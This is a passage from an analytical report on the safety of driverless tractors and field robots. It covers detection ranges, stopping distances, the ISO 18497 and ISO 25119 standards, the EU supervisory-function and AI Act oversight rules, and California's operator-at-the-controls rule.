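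The detector needs a longer range than the table gives if the person is walking towards the tractor. At 12 km/h the tractor takes about 2.5 seconds to stop, and in that time the person covers 3.5 metres at a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. The detector would have to register the person at least 8.9 metres away to prevent a collision. If a wet slope halved the braking deceleration, that distance would rise to 14 metres.

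### Obstacle detection in dust and tall crops

Suppose tall maize hides a stationary worker until the tractor is 4 metres away. At 12 km/h, the tractor travels 2.7 metres before the brakes act and hits the worker at about 8.7 km/h. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at 9.7 km/h or slower. If dust cut the detection range to 2 metres, the limit would be 5.9 km/h. A tractor that can estimate its detection range should therefore slow down as visibility worsens.

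Part 2 of ISO 18497, the international safety standard for automated farm machinery, lists reasons why a detector may miss a person or react late (ISO, 2024). Crops, dust, fog, rain and snow can hide a person, and low sun can make camera results unreliable. A thermal sensor may miss a person who is as warm as the surroundings. Other software running on the same processor can delay detection. Rough ground can also tilt a laser scanner towards the soil or the sky. A tilt of 3 degrees moves the beam up or down by about a metre at a point 20 metres away.

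ISO concludes that no sensing technology "works perfectly in all conditions" and that manufacturers can combine complementary ones. If two sensors each missed one person in 50, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one person in 2,500. But maize that hides a worker from a camera may also hide them from a lidar, and then the second sensor adds little.

A lower detection threshold reduces misses but makes the tractor stop for more thistles and fence posts, and these needless stops can also weaken safety. If each of five tractors stopped needlessly four times an hour, their supervisor would have to approve 200 restarts in a ten-hour day. After a week of needless stops, the supervisor may approve the next restart without studying the picture.

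Automatic resumption, which PTx uses when a dog has moved away, avoids many of these approvals. It is riskier with people, because a worker crouching beside a front wheel is out of the camera's view but still in danger. A cautious design would resume on its own only after tracking an animal out of the area, and would require human approval whenever the detector might have picked up a person.

A buyer needs test results for both misses and needless stops, measured at the same threshold setting. Otherwise, a manufacturer could report few misses at one setting and few needless stops at another. By the 3/n rule used earlier for audits, it would take about 3,000 approaches without a miss to show that a detector probably misses fewer than one person in 1,000. Enough of those approaches would have to be in dust, tall crops and darkness, because success on bare ground in daylight doesn't show that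 the detector can find somebody in maize. According to the summary from ISO (2024), Part 4 of the standard covers verification methods and validation principles for such machines.

### Boundaries and lost signals

Geofencing confines a machine to an area marked on its map. Part 3 of ISO 18497 covers systems that prevent a machine from unintentionally leaving its "autonomous operating zone", according to ISO (2024). The 2022 draft, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2023) circulated for comment, has clauses on boundary detection, monitoring and faults. However, the zone itself is outside the draft's scope, including its location and the type of boundary, so how far the line should be from a ditch must be decided separately.

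A tractor needs at least its stopping distance plus its position error between the point where it begins to react and the ditch. At 12 km/h, with a position error of up to 0.3 metres, this is 5.4 + 0.3, or 5.7 metres. Slowing to 5 km/h near the edge reduces the distance to 1.9 metres and leaves less land unworked. A geofence does not keep people out of the field, so the tractor still needs an obstacle detector.

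The tractor also needs an onboard timer that stops it when status messages cease, because its supervisor cannot send a stop command over a dead connection. A 2-second limit would halt the tractor at every short gap in coverage, while a 30-second limit would let it keep moving for 30 seconds when nobody could stop it remotely. The longer limit is defensible only if the tractor can detect obstacles without the connection.

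Losing the GPS signal is more urgent, because the tractor can no longer determine its position relative to the boundary. At 12 km/h, a heading error of 1 degree would move it 0.6 metres sideways in 10 seconds. The tractor should stop within a few seconds unless another sensor can confirm its position.

### Entering the safe state and restarting

A safe state requires more than stopping the wheels. A sprayer also has to shut its nozzles, or it will drench the plants beneath the boom. A tractor has to disengage the rotating shaft that drives the implement, and on a slope its brakes must hold even if the power fails.

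Raising a seeder at the end of a pass is harmless, but raising or lowering an implement after the machine has stopped for a person could be dangerous, because the person may be under or beside it. A cautious design would stop the implement where it is and leave any further movement to someone who has checked the area.

Before it moves off again, the machine should sound an alarm and allow time for people to get clear. Someone in the middle of a 12-metre seeder has to walk 6 metres to reach its end, which takes 4.3 seconds at 1.4 metres per second. A five-second siren leaves less than a second for someone who needs to stand up first. It does not protect someone whose hand is inside a seeding unit, which is why the earlier nozzle example required a switch on the machine as well as the supervisor's approval.

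### What ISO 18497 asks of manufacturers

The first part of the standard classifies combinations of functions and modes, not whole machines. ISO (2024) illustrates the terms with the height of an implement above the ground:

| Term | Who controls the height |
|---|---|
| Partially automated | The machine holds a height that the operator sets. |
| Semi-autonomous | The operator sets the height in some conditions, and the machine sets it during its other operating cycles. |
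| Autonomous | The machine sets the height throughout, without operator interaction. |

Preparing or programming the machine does not count as operator interaction under these definitions, but giving it information to handle an exception does. A tractor that waits for a supervisor to decide whether it may pass a dog is therefore interacting with an operator at that moment. On this reading, Bueno's "assisted autonomy" describes PTx's machine better than AGCO's "fully driverless".

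The ISO standard requires manufacturers to identify the significant hazards of a particular use and apply its design principles to them. ISO deliberately avoided the six levels of automation familiar from cars, because farm machines and their functions vary too much for a level alone to determine which risk measures are needed. Part 1 has clauses on starting up, operating states, alarms, monitoring and faults, and Part 2 requires measures against obstacles being missed, detected late or misclassified. Manufacturers must also tell users about the remaining risks.

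The series does not apply to forestry, to work on public roads or to machines built before it was published in July 2024. A new driverless kit fitted to a tractor built in 2020 may therefore fall outside it, although retrofit kits are one of the main ways farms get driverless tractors.

Following the standard is voluntary, but it can help a manufacturer show that a machine meets European law. The European edition of Part 1, which SIST (2024) also publishes, lists which requirements of the old machinery directive it covers. It covers starting and the reliability of control systems, but not stopping, uncontrolled movements or control circuit failure, so a manufacturer has to show by other means that a machine meets the requirements on those.

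### Reliability requirements in ISO 25119

ISO 18497 relies on ISO 25119 for electronic controls whose failure could injure someone. The four parts of ISO 25119 cover general principles and the concept, development, production and modification of a control system. Engineers rate each hazard on three factors: how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and how well a person could avoid the harm if the control failed. Together, the ratings determine the required agricultural performance level, from "a" (least demanding) to "e".

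The third factor depends on where the person is. If the steering fails, a driver in the cab may be able to brake in time, while a supervisor in an office cannot. Removing the driver can therefore raise the level the same steering controller must meet. The manufacturer reaches a higher level by adding a second control channel, using components that are less likely to fail dangerously, detecting more faults automatically and developing the software more rigorously.

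These measures address faults in the control system, but they do not ensure that a working AI model will recognise a person. ISO 13849-1, a general machinery standard that ISO 18497 also cites, sets level "d" at less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a tractor's electronics met level "d", but its detector missed one person in 1,000, and somebody stepped into the tractor's path once every 100 hours. The detector would then miss a person once every 100,000 hours on average, at least ten times as often as the electronics failed dangerously. A manufacturer could advertise the electronics as certified without having dealt with this larger risk.

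### The European Union's supervisory function

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the old machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III describes a "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machinery. *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm machinery manufacturers' association CEMA, explains that the machine must send information and alerts to the supervisor, who can stop and restart it.

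The regulation allows the supervisor only to give these commands and to move the machine into a safe position. These functions may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. A supervisor in the office who received a text alert without a picture could not lawfully restart the machine. This rule agrees with the evidence on handover, although a camera view might still not show the worker behind the wheel.

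The regulation describes the supervision as remote and non-permanent, so the supervisor does not have to watch continuously. This is less demanding than the full-time supervision that Maritan and colleagues thought European law required when they calculated its cost. But the machine must not operate if the supervisory function is not active. Hexagon's proposal that machines should keep working safely when the connection drops may be hard to reconcile with this rule, depending on how long the connection can be lost before the function counts as inactive.

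The regulation largely leaves tractors to a separate type-approval law, Regulation 167/2013, though it covers machinery mounted on them. A purpose-built field robot may therefore need a supervisory function that a driverless tractor doing the same job does not.

### When the AI Act's human-oversight duty reaches farm machines

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. For farm machines, this would matter mainly where AI performs a safety function, such as detecting people. A weed classifier would not normally count as high-risk.

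The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how this duty applies to machinery by moving the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. In practice, this exempts machinery from the Act's own technical requirements for high-risk AI, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. Manufacturers should therefore not need a second conformity assessment.

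According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a page on an unofficial guide to the AI Act, the European Commission must still write the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into the machinery regulation, and the new rules should apply by 2 August 2028. A driverless field robot will have to meet the supervisory-function rule from January 2027, but until the new rules apply, it will have no directly applicable AI Act duty. Tractors were already in Section B under their own law, so the Commission has to take the AI requirements into account when it adopts the relevant detailed rules for them.

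Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change, arguing that workers can die if AI fails in a safety function, so robust requirements are necessary. Whether moving the requirements weakens them depends on what the Commission writes. If it carries over Article 14 in full, workers will get much the same protection, but later.

### California's rule on an operator at the controls

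California requires self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" when it is moving under its own power. The rule, Title 8, section 3441(b), dates from the 1970s. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and keep people from jumping off moving machines.

The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Review* (2019) sets out an exception to the rule for slow machines. The operator may stand away from the normal driving position if the controls are no more than 10 feet (3 metres) away and easy to reach without climbing. The operator must also be able to see the machine's path and anyone nearby, and the machine may not exceed 2 mph. The tractor in the New Zealand death would have failed these conditions, because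 it reached more than twice that speed and the worker had to climb to its controls.

Manufacturers have twice asked California to change the rule. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers wanted to let operators leave the machine if they followed the manufacturer's instructions, according to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board. The board refused in 2019, after the workplace safety agency Cal/OSHA found a "dearth of empirical study". The tractor maker Monarch petitioned in 2021, proposing conditions taken from its temporary experimental variance, a state permit to run a trial. Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reports that the board rejected this petition by four votes to three.

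In that case Cal/OSHA argued that a rule can cover self-driving tractors even if its text does not mention them. It later issued a memo allowing driverless machines only where no workers are in the zone of danger, according to Agri-Pulse. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, similarly thinks the rule allows machines to work in a field without employees, as six robots do when they treat vines at night near Hopland. The Mendocino Voice (2026) notes that Cal/OSHA has not confirmed her reading.

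The rule had not changed by 31 August 2026. An advisory committee with manufacturers, growers, worker organisations, regulators and engineers met three times, most recently in August 2025. Staff have since drafted options but not published them. The Mendocino Voice found no item on autonomous equipment in the board's agendas for January to August 2026.

### Great Britain and a comparison

In Great Britain, regulation 29 of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 requires employers to ensure that remotely controlled equipment stops automatically when it leaves its control range, if its movement puts people at risk. If the equipment could crush or hit someone, it must also have features that guard against this. The rule was designed for machines that a person steers from a distance, so it is less clear how it applies to machines that steer themselves. General duties to protect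 workers and the public apply to both.

| | Where the person may be | What the person must be able to do | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery regulation, from January 2027 | At a distance | Receive alerts, see the working area, stop and restart the machine | Protect people without constant human control, and not operate if supervision is inactive |
| California, section 3441(b) | At the controls, or within 10 feet at up to 2 mph | Control and stop the machine directly | Nothing specific to autonomous machines |
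| Great Britain, regulation 29 | Within control range | Control the machine remotely | Stop on leaving control range, and guard against crushing or impact |

California relies on a person beside the controls, while the EU has the machine respond to urgent hazards and leaves slower decisions to the supervisor. The EU's division suits the stopping distances better, provided that the detector works. If the detector misses somebody, a supervisor who meets every legal requirement still cannot rescue them. Under California's rule, the operator could still intervene, but only if they are paying attention.

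### The dispute over keeping a person on the machine

The main safety argument for a person aboard is that they can notice what the sensors miss. They can hear a shout or feel the wheels slip. In the earlier example, a driver looking ahead at 12 km/h stops within 8.8 metres, compared with 38.8 metres for a remote supervisor. But if the driver turns round for 3 seconds to check the seeder, the tractor travels another 10 metres before they react. Drivers were in the cab during the pylon accidents with automatic steering, so having a person aboard does not guarantee that anyone is watching the machine's path.

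A machine with nobody aboard cannot crush its driver in a rollover, which weakens one of the original reasons for California's rule. Godwin mentions rollovers among the injuries that the technology could prevent. *Cal/OSHA Considering Autonomous Equipment for Agriculture*, an article in the trade newsletter Cal-OSHA Reporter, adds that fewer farmworkers in the field would mean fewer heat and motion injuries. That is true of the workers who leave the field, but it does not show that a driverless tractor is safe for those who still work near it.

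According to Precision Farming Dealer, equipment dealers told the board that autonomous technology had proven reliable and pointed to robots that will interact with customers who have no special training. Neither point shows that a tractor can detect a crouching worker through dust, and a plan to put robots among customers does not show that the robots are safe.

Worker organisations on the Californian committee included the UFW Foundation and the Teamsters. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers, described an impasse in which labour unions wanted data from California workplaces but the law prevented anyone from collecting it. The unions' request is reasonable because crops, terrain and working practices affect the risk. The growers' complaint is also fair, because in 2022 the board refused to change the rule and told its staff to monitor Monarch's trial. Monarch then laid off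 97 workers in November 2025.

The state could collect part of the missing evidence without putting anyone in danger. If Cal/OSHA confirms that the rule allows driverless work in empty fields, manufacturers could drive tractors at dummies in dust, darkness and tall vines while an independent body counted how often the tractors failed to stop. Such tests would not show how workers behave around driverless machines, such as whether they step in front of a tractor because it has always stopped before. Studying that would require a trial among workers, with an attentive operator aboard at first.

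California is already introducing driverless vehicles to its roads in stages. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply for commercial use, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The rules also set qualifications for remote staff and require data on collisions. A similar scheme for farms would meet the unions' demand for local data and give manufacturers a route to approval.

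The rules could also vary with the machine, as Godwin recommends. The Hopland robots weigh about 900 pounds (408 kilograms), roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and spray rig. At 12 km/h, the tractor would carry about 110 times the kinetic energy (½mv²) of a robot moving at an assumed 1 metre per second. It is reasonable to require a person on the tractor while workers are nearby until the tractor's detector has passed independent tests in those conditions. The same requirement is much harder to justify for a light, slow robot that works at night in a field without people.
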